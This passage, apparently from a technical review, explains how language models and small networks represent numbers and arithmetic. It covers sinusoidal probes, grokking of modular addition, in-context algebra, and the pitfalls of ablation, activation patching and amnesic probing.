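Here $x$ is the token's vector and $s_i$ is a fixed description of the number $i$. The probe learns the matrices $W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$, which convert $x$ and $s_i$ into lists of 100 numbers so that the probe can compare them. In one version, $s_i$ contains the binary digits of $i$, and in the sinusoidal version, it contains sines and cosines of $i$ at many frequencies.

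To see how the sinusoidal probe works, take the number 42 and three waves with periods 10, 100 and 1,000 (chosen here for simplicity). Each wave places the numbers around a circle. On the first circle, 42 is 0.2 of a turn past a whole number of turns, at the point (0.31, 0.95). On the second it is at 0.42 of a turn, or (−0.88, 0.48), and on the third at 0.042 of a turn, or (0.97, 0.26). Suppose the probe's first matrix extracts exactly these six numbers from the token's vector. The score of a candidate $i$ is then

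$$\cos\frac{2\pi(i-42)}{10} + \cos\frac{2\pi(i-42)}{100} + \cos\frac{2\pi(i-42)}{1000}$$

| Candidate | Period 10 | Period 100 | Period 1,000 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 3.000 |
| 43 | 0.809 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 2.807 |
| 47 | −1.000 | 0.951 | 1.000 | 0.951 |
| 52 | 1.000 | 0.809 | 0.998 | 2.807 |
| 142 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.809 | 2.809 |

The fast wave separates 42 from 43, and the slower waves separate 42 from 52 and 142. The probe therefore identifies 42 by a clear margin, even if the vector is slightly noisy. A linear probe cannot do this with the same six numbers, because no weighted sum of them equals $i$ for every $i$ from 0 to 999.

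On almost every model, the sinusoidal probe was nearly perfect and beat the other three. The binary version has the same learned parts and differs only in the fixed description, so the extra weights alone don't explain the success. As a control, Kadlčík and colleagues also tested the probes on random vectors and on the real vectors in shuffled order, and accuracy was zero both times.

This result is compatible with the encoders' poor performance on financial questions, because Kadlčík and colleagues read single tokens at a language model's input, whereas Deng and colleagues compared pooled vectors for whole sentences. A code made of waves can also be exact without placing numbers in order of size. In the worked example, the vector for 42 is about as close to the vector for 142 as to the vector for 43, and much closer to both than to the vector for 47. Cosine similarity would therefore be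 a poor way to find the larger of two numbers in such a code. A researcher could look for this kind of code in encoders by training a sinusoidal probe on the pooled embeddings of the 1,000 shareholder sentences.

### Probe errors and arithmetic errors

Kadlčík and colleagues also asked whether the numbers the probe misreads cause mistakes in arithmetic. They had the models add pairs of numbers from 1 to 499 and subtract pairs from 1 to 999. For each wrong answer, they checked whether the probe had misread either input. In the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2, 41% of the addition errors involved a misread number. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, the share was 8% for addition and zero for subtraction.

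We need to compare these percentages with the share of *all* problems that involve a misread number. We can calculate that share for the smallest Llama 3 model, where the probe misread only 0, 4, 977 and 999. Of these, only 4 can be an input in the addition problems. It appears in 0.4% of those problems but in 4.6% of the errors, more than ten times the rate expected by chance. In subtraction, 0.6% of the problems contain 4, 977 or 999, but only 0.4% of the errors do. So for this model, misread numbers are linked to errors in addition but not in subtraction.

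Kadlčík and colleagues got more direct evidence from an intervention. They froze the probe, adjusted the four misread vectors until the probe could read them correctly, and put the new vectors back into the model. On additions with one of these numbers as an input or answer, the error rate dropped from 17.6% to 13.0%, and on multiplications from 8.5% to 7.7%.

The change in the answers suggests that the model uses the pattern the probe found. But the experiment covers four tokens in one model, a scale Kadlčík and colleagues call anecdotal, and most of the errors remained after the repair. Useful controls would include making random changes of the same size to the four vectors and applying the same repair to numbers that the probe already decodes correctly.

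The 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 is an exception to the pattern. Its number vectors show little of the wave structure, and the sinusoidal probe does badly on them. Yet the model got only 0.05% of additions and 0.37% of subtractions wrong. Of the models tested, only Phi 4 did better on addition, with no errors.

A researcher who had probed only this model might have concluded that it represents numbers poorly. That would be the same mistake as inferring imprecise numbers from the failure of linear probes on Llama 3. A probe can fail because it looks for the wrong pattern. OLMo 2 32B may use a different code, or its later layers may look up each token and convert it into waves. The probes read only the starting vectors, so they can't distinguish between these possibilities. (In other language models, researchers have found numbers arranged along a helix in the inner layers, as the section on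 two-digit arithmetic describes.)

OLMo 2 32B adds well without waves at its input, so the near-perfect probe readings from Llama 3 do not establish that a model needs those waves to add.

### Correct and incorrect sums in SONAR

A vector could contain the exact value of every number in an equation without containing whether the equation is true. Nellessen looked for information about whether equations are true in the vectors of SONAR, a text autoencoder from Meta. A text autoencoder encodes a text as a single vector and decodes that vector into approximately the same text (*Literature Review of Text AutoEncoders*). SONAR's vector has 1,024 numbers (Pochinkov and Darmawan, 2025, *SONAR SAEs*).

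Nellessen embedded sentences of the form "The result of X + Y is Z", where Z was either the correct sum or a random number. A logistic regression on the frozen embeddings correctly classified 80% of the training sentences and 76% of the test sentences. With subtraction and multiplication, it scored below chance. The same method distinguished grammatical sentences from jumbled ones with 93% accuracy, and working Python functions from broken ones with 96% accuracy.

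Nellessen also used principal component analysis to plot the sums in two dimensions, and plotted the probe's scores. The scores of the correct sums formed two groups, and the probe classified one group as incorrect. It would help to know what the sums in that group have in common. If they were mostly sums of small numbers, for instance, the probe might have learned to detect the size of the answer.

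The study's hypothesis is that an autoencoder learns about correctness because text that follows rules is easier to compress and reconstruct. For arithmetic, though, Nellessen thinks the result probably reflects patterns in the training data rather than calculation. The study took about four days, used only two methods of analysis, and includes a warning that linear probes can pick up spurious patterns.

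Many surface cues could explain an accuracy of 76%. If all the numbers are positive, a correct sum is larger than both X and Y, but a random answer often isn't. If the random answers come from the same range as X and Y, about a third will be larger than both. A rule that checks only this will then be right on every correct sum and two thirds of the incorrect ones, for an accuracy of 83% on a balanced dataset. If the range is twice as wide, so that it covers all possible sums, the rule's accuracy is 67%.

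Other cues are just as simple. Half of all random answers have the wrong parity, so checking parity alone gives 75% accuracy. A wrong answer may also have the wrong number of digits. Small sums such as 2 + 2 = 4 appear often in ordinary text, so the model may encode them as familiar phrases.

The probe could also do the addition itself. If the embedding stores the sizes of X, Y and Z along separate directions, a linear probe can compute Z − X − Y. It can then reject sums whose answer is too small, but it can't test whether the result is exactly zero, because it accepts everything above its threshold. If half the sums are correct and the wrong answers are too large as often as too small, the probe will be right 75% of the time, even though the encoder has only stored three numbers.

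These explanations don't easily account for the result on subtraction, which offers similar cues. The answer should never exceed X, and a linear probe can compute Z − X + Y just as easily. Yet the probe did worse than chance, which may be noise from a small dataset. It may also be that each true equation was paired with a false one that had the same X and Y, and that a random split put one in the training set and the other in the test set. A probe that memorised X and Y would then give the test equation the same label as its training partner, which is always wrong.

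A better test would use wrong answers that are 10 too large or 10 too small. These have the same last digit as the correct sum and usually the same number of digits, and their size is a much weaker cue. All sentences with the same X and Y should also go on the same side of the split.

### Arithmetic by design

Some researchers build arithmetic into the vectors instead of relying on training to produce it. Bae and Lee (2026), in *Numbers Already Carry Their Own Embeddings*, represent a fraction by its ordinary value together with its digits in several *p*-adic systems, one for each of a few prime numbers $p$. To find the first $N$ of these digits for a fraction $n/m$, they solve

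$$m\,x \equiv n \pmod{p^N}$$

which means that $mx$ and $n$ leave the same remainder after division by $p^N$. They then write $x$ in base $p$. (This requires that $p$ does not divide $m$.)

For 7/5 with $p = 2$ and $N = 5$, the solution is $x = 27$. This is because 5 × 27 = 135, which leaves a remainder of 7 after division by 32. In binary, 27 is 11011. Adding 1 to the fraction gives 12/5, and adding 1 to 27 gives 28, which is correct because 5 × 28 = 140 leaves a remainder of 12. Adding or multiplying fractions matches adding or multiplying their codes, provided we keep only the remainder after division by 32.

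However, the match holds for the codes read as numbers, not for the vectors of digits that a network receives. Adding 00001 to 11011 coordinate by coordinate gives 11012, whereas the code for 12/5 is 11100, so a network that uses these vectors still has to learn to carry.

Bae and Lee trained two small transformers, one with their vectors and one with an ordinary table of learned vectors, on six classification tasks from algebraic combinatorics. Their vectors raised accuracy from 51.5% to 100% on recognising valid "weaving patterns" in matrices of whole numbers from 1 to 7, and from 45.1% to 91.1% on sorting directed graphs into seven classes. The two models tied at 66.3% on one version of a task about lattice paths.

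On a smaller version of the weaving task, the model with the new vectors also scored 100%, but its loss was 0.6897, close to the 0.6931 of a model that gives both classes a probability of one half. Either the model was barely confident in its answers or there is an error in the reported numbers. The two transformers also encoded positions differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the *p*-adic digits.

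Bae and Lee built the arithmetic into these vectors themselves. One coordinate is a whole number's remainder after division by 2, so a probe for that remainder would succeed before anyone had trained a network. Its success would confirm that their program computes the digits correctly. The sinusoidal probe's success on Llama 3 is more informative about learning, because Llama's developers did not put waves into the number vectors.

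Sadeghi, Momtazi and Safabakhsh (2026), in *Neural Isomorphic Fields*, combine design and learning. They train an autoencoder that turns a decimal number into 52 slots of ten numbers each, one slot for each decimal place and a few to spare. They also train two networks, which they call operators, to add and multiply these embeddings. If $\varphi(a)$ is the embedding of $a$, and $\dot{+}$ and $\dot{\times}$ are the operators, the aim is

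$$\varphi(a+b) = \varphi(a)\,\dot{+}\,\varphi(b), \qquad \varphi(ab) = \varphi(a)\,\dot{\times}\,\varphi(b)$$

The system decoded 100.00% of sums and 99.98% of products correctly on new numbers. It also satisfied the distributive law, $a(b+c) = ab + ac$, in 99.92% of cases.

We learn little about an embedding from the equations alone, as Sadeghi and colleagues point out. For any encoder that gives different numbers different vectors, we can define the operator to decode both vectors, add the numbers, and encode the result. Both equations then hold exactly, even if the vectors are random. An unrestricted probe that does all the algebra has the same problem. The equations are informative only if we restrict the operators and require them to work on pairs outside their training data.

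These operators already contain a good deal of arithmetic. Each one processes the two embeddings in both orders and adds the results, so $a + b$ and $b + a$ always match. The multiplication operator also has fixed connections that group digits belonging to the same column of a long multiplication, and it receives the correct intermediate results during training. Without them, only 10% of products were correct.

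Training still affects the embeddings. Sadeghi and colleagues trained one encoder only to reconstruct numbers, froze it, and then trained the operators on its vectors. Addition was at least 99.95% accurate, but multiplication reached only 29% to 44%, depending on the length of the numbers. The decoder could reconstruct almost every number, so the digits were present in the embeddings, but not in a form that this multiplication operator could use.

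In another experiment, Sadeghi and colleagues connected the frozen system to Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model. The combined system was 98.7% accurate at adding numbers with 14 to 20 digits. Accuracy fell to 18.0% with the operators switched off and to 2.3% with the vectors of the wrong numbers, so the answers depend on the embeddings. But the language model only selects which numbers to combine, and the operators do the calculation, so these results are not evidence that the language model has learned to add long numbers.

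The architecture specifies a slot for each decimal place, but the system learns how to represent the digit in that slot. In all three training runs, waves with periods 10 and 5 accounted for 87% to 95% of the variation between digits. In one run, the digits lay around a ring in order from 0 to 9, with 9 next to 0. This resembles the waves in Llama's number vectors, although the sine and cosine units in this system's operators may have encouraged the result. Training the whole system without those units would show whether the ring still appears.

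## Small networks trained on group operations

Small networks that learn addition from scratch also develop waves, and researchers have worked out from the weights how some of these networks use the waves. The tasks come from group theory.

A group is a magma with three further properties. The operation is associative, one element (the identity) leaves every element unchanged when combined with it, and every element has an inverse that combines with it to give the identity. For example, the hours on a clock form a group under addition modulo 12, which keeps only the remainder after division by 12. In this group, 10 + 5 = 3, the identity is 0 (twelve o'clock), and the inverse of 5 is 7.

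### Addition as rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible sums as training data. The network soon got all the training sums right but did badly on the others, until its test accuracy rose to nearly 100% after about 10,000 passes through the data. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

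The network's embedding gives each number $a$ the coordinates $\cos wa$ and $\sin wa$, where $w = 2\pi k/113$ for some whole number $k$. This places the numbers around a circle. To add $a$ and $b$, the later layers add their angles, using

$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa\,\cos wb - \sin wa\,\sin wb$$
$$\sin w(a+b) = \sin wa\,\cos wb + \cos wa\,\sin wb$$

On an ordinary clock, each hour is 30°. To add 10 and 5, we place 10 at 300°, or (0.5, −0.866), and 5 at 150°, or (−0.866, 0.5). The first formula gives −0.433 + 0.433 = 0, and the second gives 0.75 + 0.25 = 1. The point (0, 1) is at 90°, which is the position of 3.

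The network then gives each possible answer $c$ the score

$$\cos w(a+b-c) = \cos w(a+b)\,\cos wc + \sin w(a+b)\,\sin wc$$

In the clock example, the right answer, 3, scores 1, and its neighbours, 2 and 4, score 0.87. With 113 numbers in order around one circle, the neighbours of the right answer would score 0.998, so a little noise could cause an error. The network avoids this by using five circles, with $k$ equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adding their scores. If all five circles count equally, the right answer scores 5 and its neighbours score about −2.

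A sinusoidal probe like the one that read numbers from Llama 3 might have found these circles, but it could not have shown that the network uses them to add. Nanda and colleagues examined the weights that convert the last layer's 512 neurons into scores for the answers. These weights depend almost entirely on ten directions, a cosine and a sine direction for each circle. Along those directions, the neurons' values closely matched $\cos w(a+b)$ and $\sin w(a+b)$, as the algorithm requires.

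They confirmed this with ablations. When they kept only the ten directions, the network's loss halved. When they removed only those ten, the loss rose from almost zero to 5.27, which is worse than giving all 113 answers the same probability (4.73). Beckmann and Queloz offer this network as an example of principled understanding.

The embedding also contained a sixth circle, which a probe could detect but which the later layers hardly used.

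Test accuracy can mislead in the opposite way, by staying low after a network has learned an algorithm. Nanda and colleagues tracked the five frequencies during training and found that the network had built the rotation algorithm before its test accuracy improved. Memorised answers interfered with the algorithm until weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, removed them.

### The same circles with a different calculation

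*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compares two networks that add modulo 59: a standard transformer and one whose attention was fixed to give both numbers equal weight. Both networks arranged the numbers in circles. According to Zhong and colleagues, the standard transformer added angles, an algorithm they call the Clock, while the other used a different algorithm, the Pizza.

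The Pizza algorithm averages the two vectors. On an ordinary clock, the midpoint between 10 and 5 is (−0.18, −0.18), and the midpoint between 1 and 2 is (0.68, 0.68). Both pairs add up to 3 on the clock, and the midpoints of all pairs that add up to 3 lie on the same line through the centre. The network can therefore find the answer from the line the midpoint is on. Since the midpoint may fall on either side of the centre, this requires taking absolute values, which an ordinary layer of neurons can do easily. The Clock algorithm needs to multiply its inputs, and it can use attention for this.

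The two algorithms give the answer $c$ different scores:

$$\text{Clock:}\quad \cos w(a+b-c)$$
$$\text{Pizza:}\quad \left|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos w(a+b-c)$$

The extra factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. The right answer always scores 1 with the Clock, but with the Pizza it scores 0.97 for 1 + 2 and only 0.26 for 10 + 5. The Pizza fails completely for numbers on opposite sides of the clock, because their midpoint is always the centre. For example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. Using several circles reduces the problem, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle may be close together on another. The network with fixed attention got 32.8% of sums right when Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle, and 91.4% when they kept three.

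"The Clock and the Pizza" identifies the algorithms by comparing these formulas with the networks' scores. For each circle in the network with fixed attention, the Pizza formula explains about 99% of the variation in scores and the Clock formula about 75%. The paper also measures how the score changes when one input vector changes slightly. The Pizza uses only the average of the two vectors, so a small change to either one has the same effect on the score, while in the Clock the effect of changing one vector depends on the other. The effects for the two inputs have an average cosine similarity of 0.99 in the network with fixed attention and 0.33 in the standard one.

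Finding circles in a network's embeddings does not show which calculation the network then performs. Circles are also not required for addition. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained met their criterion for circular embeddings. Others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves and could still add perfectly.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that the two architectures learn different algorithms. They grouped all the neurons that contribute to each representation, compared hundreds of circuits, and concluded that the representations are geometrically equivalent. The disagreement may be partly about how much detail an algorithm's description should include. At a coarse level, the Clock and the Pizza both combine two points on a circle and read off the sum. But their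 formulas give different scores for 10 + 5. So even if trained networks are more alike than Zhong and colleagues thought, circles in the embedding do not determine what a network calculates from them.

Networks that multiply modulo a prime also have embeddings made of a few waves, but the waves appear only if we write the numbers as powers of a suitable base and order them by exponent. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, so every number except 0 is a power of 3. To multiply 2 by 6, we write them as 3² and 3³ and add the exponents, which gives 3⁵, or 5. This is also the remainder when we divide 12 by 7. Multiplication thus becomes addition around a circle. If we order the numbers by size instead, the networks seem to use every frequency at once, which makes their method look much harder to interpret. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this apparent complexity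 to the analysis.

### Group concepts in trained networks

Working out a network's algorithm takes a lot of manual effort. Kvinge, Aguilar and colleagues (2026), in *Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds?*, tried less laborious tests to see whether networks pick up concepts that are never stated in their training data. They trained transformers and simple feed-forward networks on cyclic groups (modular addition), symmetric groups (all the ways to rearrange $n$ objects), and dihedral groups (the rotations and reflections of a regular polygon).

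They looked for commutativity, the special role of the identity, and subgroups (smaller groups inside a group, such as the even numbers in addition modulo 100). Their evidence came from changes during training, performance on selected inputs held out of training, and the networks' internal vectors.

| Concept | During training | On held-out inputs | In internal vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commutativity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
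| Identity | No | No | No test |
| Subgroups | No | No test | Yes |

To test commutativity, they measured how often a network gives $a + b$ and $b + a$ the same answer, whether or not it is correct. Any network that has learned to add will do this, so they compared it with how often the network gives the same answer to two unrelated sums with the same total, such as 10 + 5 and 1 + 14. Agreement rose earlier in training for swapped pairs than for unrelated pairs, and the internal vectors for swapped pairs were also more similar.

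The held-out test left out of training every sum that contained a chosen number. On sums with that number, networks that added modulo 100 gave $a + b$ and $b + a$ the same answer more often than the 1% expected from two independent random guesses. This is weak evidence that they learned commutativity, because a network that mostly chose among ten answers would give matching ones about 10% of the time by chance. In a transformer, $a + b$ and $b + a$ also consist of the same two vectors in different positions, so the architecture itself makes matching answers more likely. Kvinge and colleagues consider each of their commutativity tests weak alone and more persuasive in combination, though they say that what the networks learned is not robust.

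The networks showed no sign of treating the identity as special. Accuracy on sums like $a + 0$ rose at the same rate as accuracy on all sums, and no network could reliably predict that $a + 0 = a$ for an $a$ missing from its training inputs. One possible reason is that the rule has little effect on the loss, since it covers only 199 of the 10,000 sums modulo 100. The held-out test may also be too hard, because the feed-forward networks have one unit for $a$ as an input and another for $a$ as an answer, and nothing indicates that the two units stand for the same number.

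The tests give conflicting results for subgroups. Networks did not learn the operation within a subgroup any earlier than the rest of the operation. But linear probes could often detect whether both inputs belonged to a given subgroup, and they did better on this than on a control task that used a random set of the same size.

The probes' success doesn't show that the networks use subgroups as such. If a network adds modulo 100 by rotation, one of its waves might have period 2, equal to 1 for even numbers and −1 for odd ones. A probe could then recognise pairs of even numbers from a wave that the network uses only to add. Kvinge and colleagues did not intervene on the vectors to test whether the networks use subgroups.

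The probe results also varied a lot between training runs. In some networks that had learned the operation well, the probe's accuracy was close to chance. For rearrangements of five objects, the probes failed on transformers that had learned the task within 20 to 50 passes through the data, but succeeded on ones that took more than 100. A network can therefore perform the operation accurately without representing the subgroup in a form that a linear probe can read.

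### Symbols with no fixed meaning

In all these networks, each symbol always stands for the same element, so training can store facts about the element in the symbol's starting vector. *In-Context Algebra* (Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) uses a task that makes this impossible. Each training sequence contains 200 facts such as kb = r, written with up to 16 symbols. The symbols are assigned to group elements at random for each sequence, so k may be the identity in one sequence and a reflection in the next. A fixed vector for k cannot store which element k stands for, so the network has to infer the answer from the other facts in the sequence.

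The main model is a four-layer transformer trained on cyclic groups of 3 to 10 elements and dihedral groups of 6, 8 and 10 elements. It was almost perfect on test questions even when the sequence contained neither the fact being tested nor its reversed form. It was also almost perfect on the three eight-element groups absent from its training data.

The network could answer many questions in more than one way. If k is the identity, it could answer "kb = ?" by copying an earlier kb = b, or by inferring from kr = r that k is the identity. Todd and colleagues therefore built five sets of sequences, each containing the facts that one strategy needs. For every strategy except direct copying, they removed exact copies of the fact being asked about. For the last three strategies in the table, they also removed its reversed form.

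| Strategy | Example | Accuracy with 50 facts |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | ab = c from ab = c | 100% |
| Reversed copying | ab = c from ba = c | 98% |
| Identity | ab = b from ac = c | 99% |
| Cancellation | ab = c from aa = b and ac = a | 97% |
| Associativity | ab = c from df = b, ad = e and ef = c | 60% |

Cancellation works because combining a group element with different elements always gives different results. If the group has only the elements a, b and c, and other facts that start with a already give the results a and b, then ab must be c.

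Todd and colleagues also wrote a program for each strategy and ran the programs on questions that copying could not answer. Averaged over sequence lengths, the identity rule, cancellation and associativity together solved 84.7% of these questions, and the network solved 87.3%. The strategies could therefore explain most of the network's success, but this result does not show that the network uses them, so the researchers turned to interventions.

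They first looked for the part of the network that copies. They took the output of one attention head at a time from a sequence where copying was possible and inserted it into a sequence where it was not. For one head in the last layer, this raised the probability of the copied answer by 0.91 on average. No other head had an effect above 0.08. The same head copied from reversed facts, even in dihedral groups, where ab and ba can differ. In those groups, it almost always promoted the symbol it attended to, although this was the right answer only 32.5% of the time.

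The identity rule combines two mechanisms. One head raises the scores of both symbols in the question, and the copying head lowers the score of the symbol that earlier facts identify as the identity, so the network answers with the other symbol. The last layer's vectors for questions that contain the identity form a separate cluster, regardless of which symbols appear. When the researchers shifted the vectors for 5,000 other questions towards this cluster, the network answered with one of the two symbols in the question 99.2% of the time. When they also inserted a false fact that made the left-hand symbol look like the identity, the network answered with the right-hand symbol 96.1% of the time.

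For cancellation, the researchers trained a 16-dimensional subspace to represent which symbols belong to the same group. Swapping this part of the vector between two sequences changed the answer as predicted 99.8% of the time. This is weaker evidence than the result for the copying head, because they optimised the subspace to produce these changes. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) cites a study showing that a subspace intervention can produce the expected output through a normally dormant pathway.

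The network's use of the identity contrasts with the negative result from Kvinge and colleagues, who suggest that a network is more likely to learn a concept that simplifies many cases. The two tasks fit this pattern. The identity rule applies to about 2% of sums modulo 100, but in the test by Todd and colleagues, it solves 28.7% of the questions that copying cannot answer.

Accuracy on other structures helps show how general the network's strategies are. In a finite quasigroup, each element appears exactly once in every row and column of the multiplication table, but the operation need not be associative. The network's accuracy on quasigroups was at most 50%, but it reached 100% on questions solvable by cancellation. Accuracy on magmas was close to zero, which is unsurprising because the other products in a magma don't determine the missing one.

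Even within groups, accuracy remained low on questions designed to require associativity, falling from 60% with 50 facts to 40% with 200. So a network can be almost perfect on unfamiliar groups and still be unreliable at applying one of the properties that define a group.

### Refitting the probe after an ablation

To test whether a model uses what a probe has found, researchers often delete the probe's direction from the model's vectors. If $\hat{w}$ is that direction, scaled to length 1, they replace each vector $h$ with

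$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat{w})\,\hat{w}$$

After trying to delete information from a model, researchers usually take a large drop in accuracy as evidence that the model needed the information, and no drop as evidence that it did not. Jiang argues that neither conclusion follows, because the deletion may not have removed the information.

Suppose a vector stores the same information twice, as $h = (y, y)$, where $y$ is 1 for "yes" and −1 for "no". If a probe uses the first coordinate, deleting the probe's direction leaves $(0, y)$. The probe no longer works, but a new one can read $y$ perfectly from the second coordinate. If the model's next layer uses the first coordinate, the model fails even though the vector still contains $y$. If the next layer uses the second, the model's accuracy does not change, even though the model depends on $y$.

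A simple check is to train a new probe on the altered vectors. If the new probe is as accurate as the original, the deletion has not removed the information.

Jiang tried this on three tasks that require keeping track of something along a sequence. In the parity task, the network reports whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even, which amounts to addition modulo 2. In the S₃ task, named for the group of all rearrangements of three objects, it computes the combined effect of the rearrangements so far. In bracket matching, it reports how many brackets are currently open. Jiang trained five architectures, including transformers and several networks that update a running state, such as LSTM, Mamba and Mamba-2, four times each on every task.

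After one direction was deleted, a new probe came within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of the 60 networks. The transformer itself lost almost a third of its accuracy on bracket matching, but no architecture lost more than 4.9% on parity or S₃. The networks have to output parity, so the usual interpretation of such small losses, that they didn't need to represent parity at that layer, would be strange.

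Jiang then kept deleting directions and training new probes until the probes did no better than chance, or until 100 of the 128 dimensions were gone. As a control, Jiang deleted the same number of random directions. On parity and S₃, nine of the ten combinations of task and architecture lost between 78% and 98% of their above-chance accuracy. Deleting random directions reduced that accuracy by at most 4%. The table shows four of the ten combinations, averaged over training runs.

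| Task and network | Directions deleted | New probe's accuracy (chance) | Above-chance accuracy lost | Lost with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, Mamba-2 | 66 | 51.7% (50%) | 97% | 0% |
| S₃, Mamba-2 | 77 | 18.4% (16.7%) | 98% | 2% |
| Parity, LSTM | 100 | 85.9% (50%) | 97% | 0% |
| Parity, Mamba | 72 | 51.2% (50%) | 46% | 0% |

The Mamba-2 results are good evidence that the network needed the information in a linearly readable form. By Jiang's own test, the LSTM result is not good evidence of this, because a new probe could still read parity with 85.9% accuracy after the deletions. The LSTM may have failed because it depended on the particular directions Jiang deleted. In seven of the ten combinations, at least some runs reached the limit of 100 deleted directions before probe accuracy fell to chance.

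One of the four Mamba networks trained on parity is an exception. After Jiang deleted 23 directions, a new probe was only 51.4% accurate, but the network's own accuracy did not fall. The information may have survived in a nonlinear form that linear probes cannot detect.

Nanda and colleagues had stronger grounds for interpreting their ablations because they had examined the weights that produce the answers and knew which ten directions those weights use. Refitting the probe would also improve the search test described earlier, in which a researcher deletes an encoder's direction for equivalence and checks whether 2x+6 drops in the results for 2(x+3). If 2x+6 keeps its place but a new probe can still detect equivalence in the altered embeddings, the remaining directions may still be bringing the two expressions together, so the unchanged ranking does not show that the search does not use equivalence.

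## Two-digit arithmetic inside large language models

An algorithm is much harder to work out from the weights of a large language model. GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B can add and multiply two-digit numbers, and each has between 6 and 8 billion weights. Researchers still disagree about how such models calculate. To test whether a model uses what a probe has found, they rely mainly on interventions, which can also mislead.

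### Copying a vector from one run into another

Activation patching replaces information in a model's vector with information from another input, whereas ablation removes it. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives the example of a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". A researcher saves the output of one component, such as an attention head, then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" and replaces that component's output with the saved one. If the model answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component probably helps it recall where landmarks are.

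Researchers can also patch a single direction and leave the rest of the vector alone. If $h_A$ and $h_B$ are the vectors for the two inputs and $\hat{v}$ is a direction of length 1, the patched vector is

$$h_B' = h_B + (\hat{v}\cdot h_A - \hat{v}\cdot h_B)\,\hat{v}$$

This can change the answer even if the model doesn't normally use the direction. Suppose the first of two coordinates is 1 for "yes" and −1 for "no", but no later layer reads it. The second coordinate is 0 for every input, but a later layer would make the model answer "yes" if it were positive. Then $h_A$ is (1, 0) and $h_B$ is (−1, 0). Patching along the diagonal, $\hat{v} = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$, adds (1, 1) to $h_B$ and gives (0, 1). The model now answers "yes" because the patch used the difference in the unread first coordinate to make the second positive, which activated a dormant pathway. This result could wrongly suggest that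 the diagonal normally stores the answer.

Replacing the whole vector in this example reveals the illusion, because the result is (1, 0) and the answer doesn't change when the second coordinate is still 0. Makelov and colleagues found the same illusion in a real language model that had to choose which of two names completed a sentence. A single direction in one layer seemed to encode the order of the names, although earlier work had shown that this layer contributes almost nothing to the task. They argue that the illusion is likely to be common when researchers search for the direction that changes the output most. They also found a genuine direction elsewhere in the model and confirmed it by studying the components that write to it and read from it.

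A patch that has no effect is as hard to interpret as an ablation that has none, and for the same reasons.

### Removing everything a linear probe can find

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) test whether a model uses a property by removing information about that property and measuring how much worse the model does at its own task. As in Jiang's experiments, they repeatedly train a probe and delete its directions. They stop when a new probe does about as well as always guessing the most common label.

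Elazar and colleagues applied this to the last layer of BERT. The input in this experiment included the words BERT had to predict, and before any removal it got 94% of them right.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Always guessing the most common label | Directions removed | Words right after removal | Words right after removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
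| Part of speech (45 tags) | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech (12 tags) | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Removing information about the 12 part-of-speech tags lowered BERT's accuracy by 32 percentage points, compared with 4 for removing the same number of random directions. A probe can also detect where phrases start and end, but removing that information did not lower accuracy. Across six properties, probe accuracy barely correlated with the effect of removal, though six is a small sample.

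The result for phrases depends on the task. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word BERT had to predict, as in most of its training, removing the information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%. Removing random directions lowered it only to 57.3%. BERT may therefore use phrase boundaries slightly when it has to guess a word, and not at all when it can copy the word.

The method can also remove too much. As a check, Elazar and colleagues gave BERT the true labels back and retrained its output layer. Accuracy recovered completely with the 12 part-of-speech tags but reached only 74% with grammatical relations, so the removal had destroyed other information as well. This is unsurprising because the procedure had deleted 738 directions from vectors with only 768 coordinates.

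The method can also remove too little, because it deletes only what a linear classifier can find. When the researchers removed part-of-speech information from one of the first seven layers, later layers made it available again, and probes on those later layers scored only 6 to 13 points below normal.

### Four tests on the same vectors

*Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, by Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), combines several of these methods to study addition and multiplication. For each quantity, such as a digit or a carry, they asked whether it can be decoded, what shape its values form, whether that shape belongs to the quantity itself, and whether the model's answer depends on the shape. Decodability and use are also the first and last of the four earlier claims about encoders. The study does not test transfer.

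Every problem used numbers from 0 to 99 and the same short prompt, ending in an expression such as 23*17=. The researchers read the model's vector at the final equals sign, just before the answer, at five layers each of GPT-J, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B. They listed 51 quantities for addition and 57 for multiplication. Across three models and five layers, this gives 1,620 combinations, which they call cells.

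The running example is 23 × 17 = 391. In the written method, we first multiply the units digits, 3 × 7 = 21, then write down 1 and carry 2. The quantities for this problem include the two units digits (3 and 7), their product (21), the carry (2), and the last digit of the answer (1).

To test decodability, the researchers averaged the vectors for each value of a quantity and checked whether the averages differed more than they would if the values were shuffled. By this standard, 1,445 of the 1,620 cells (89%) were decodable. Another 155 had too little data to test, so almost 99% of the testable cells passed.

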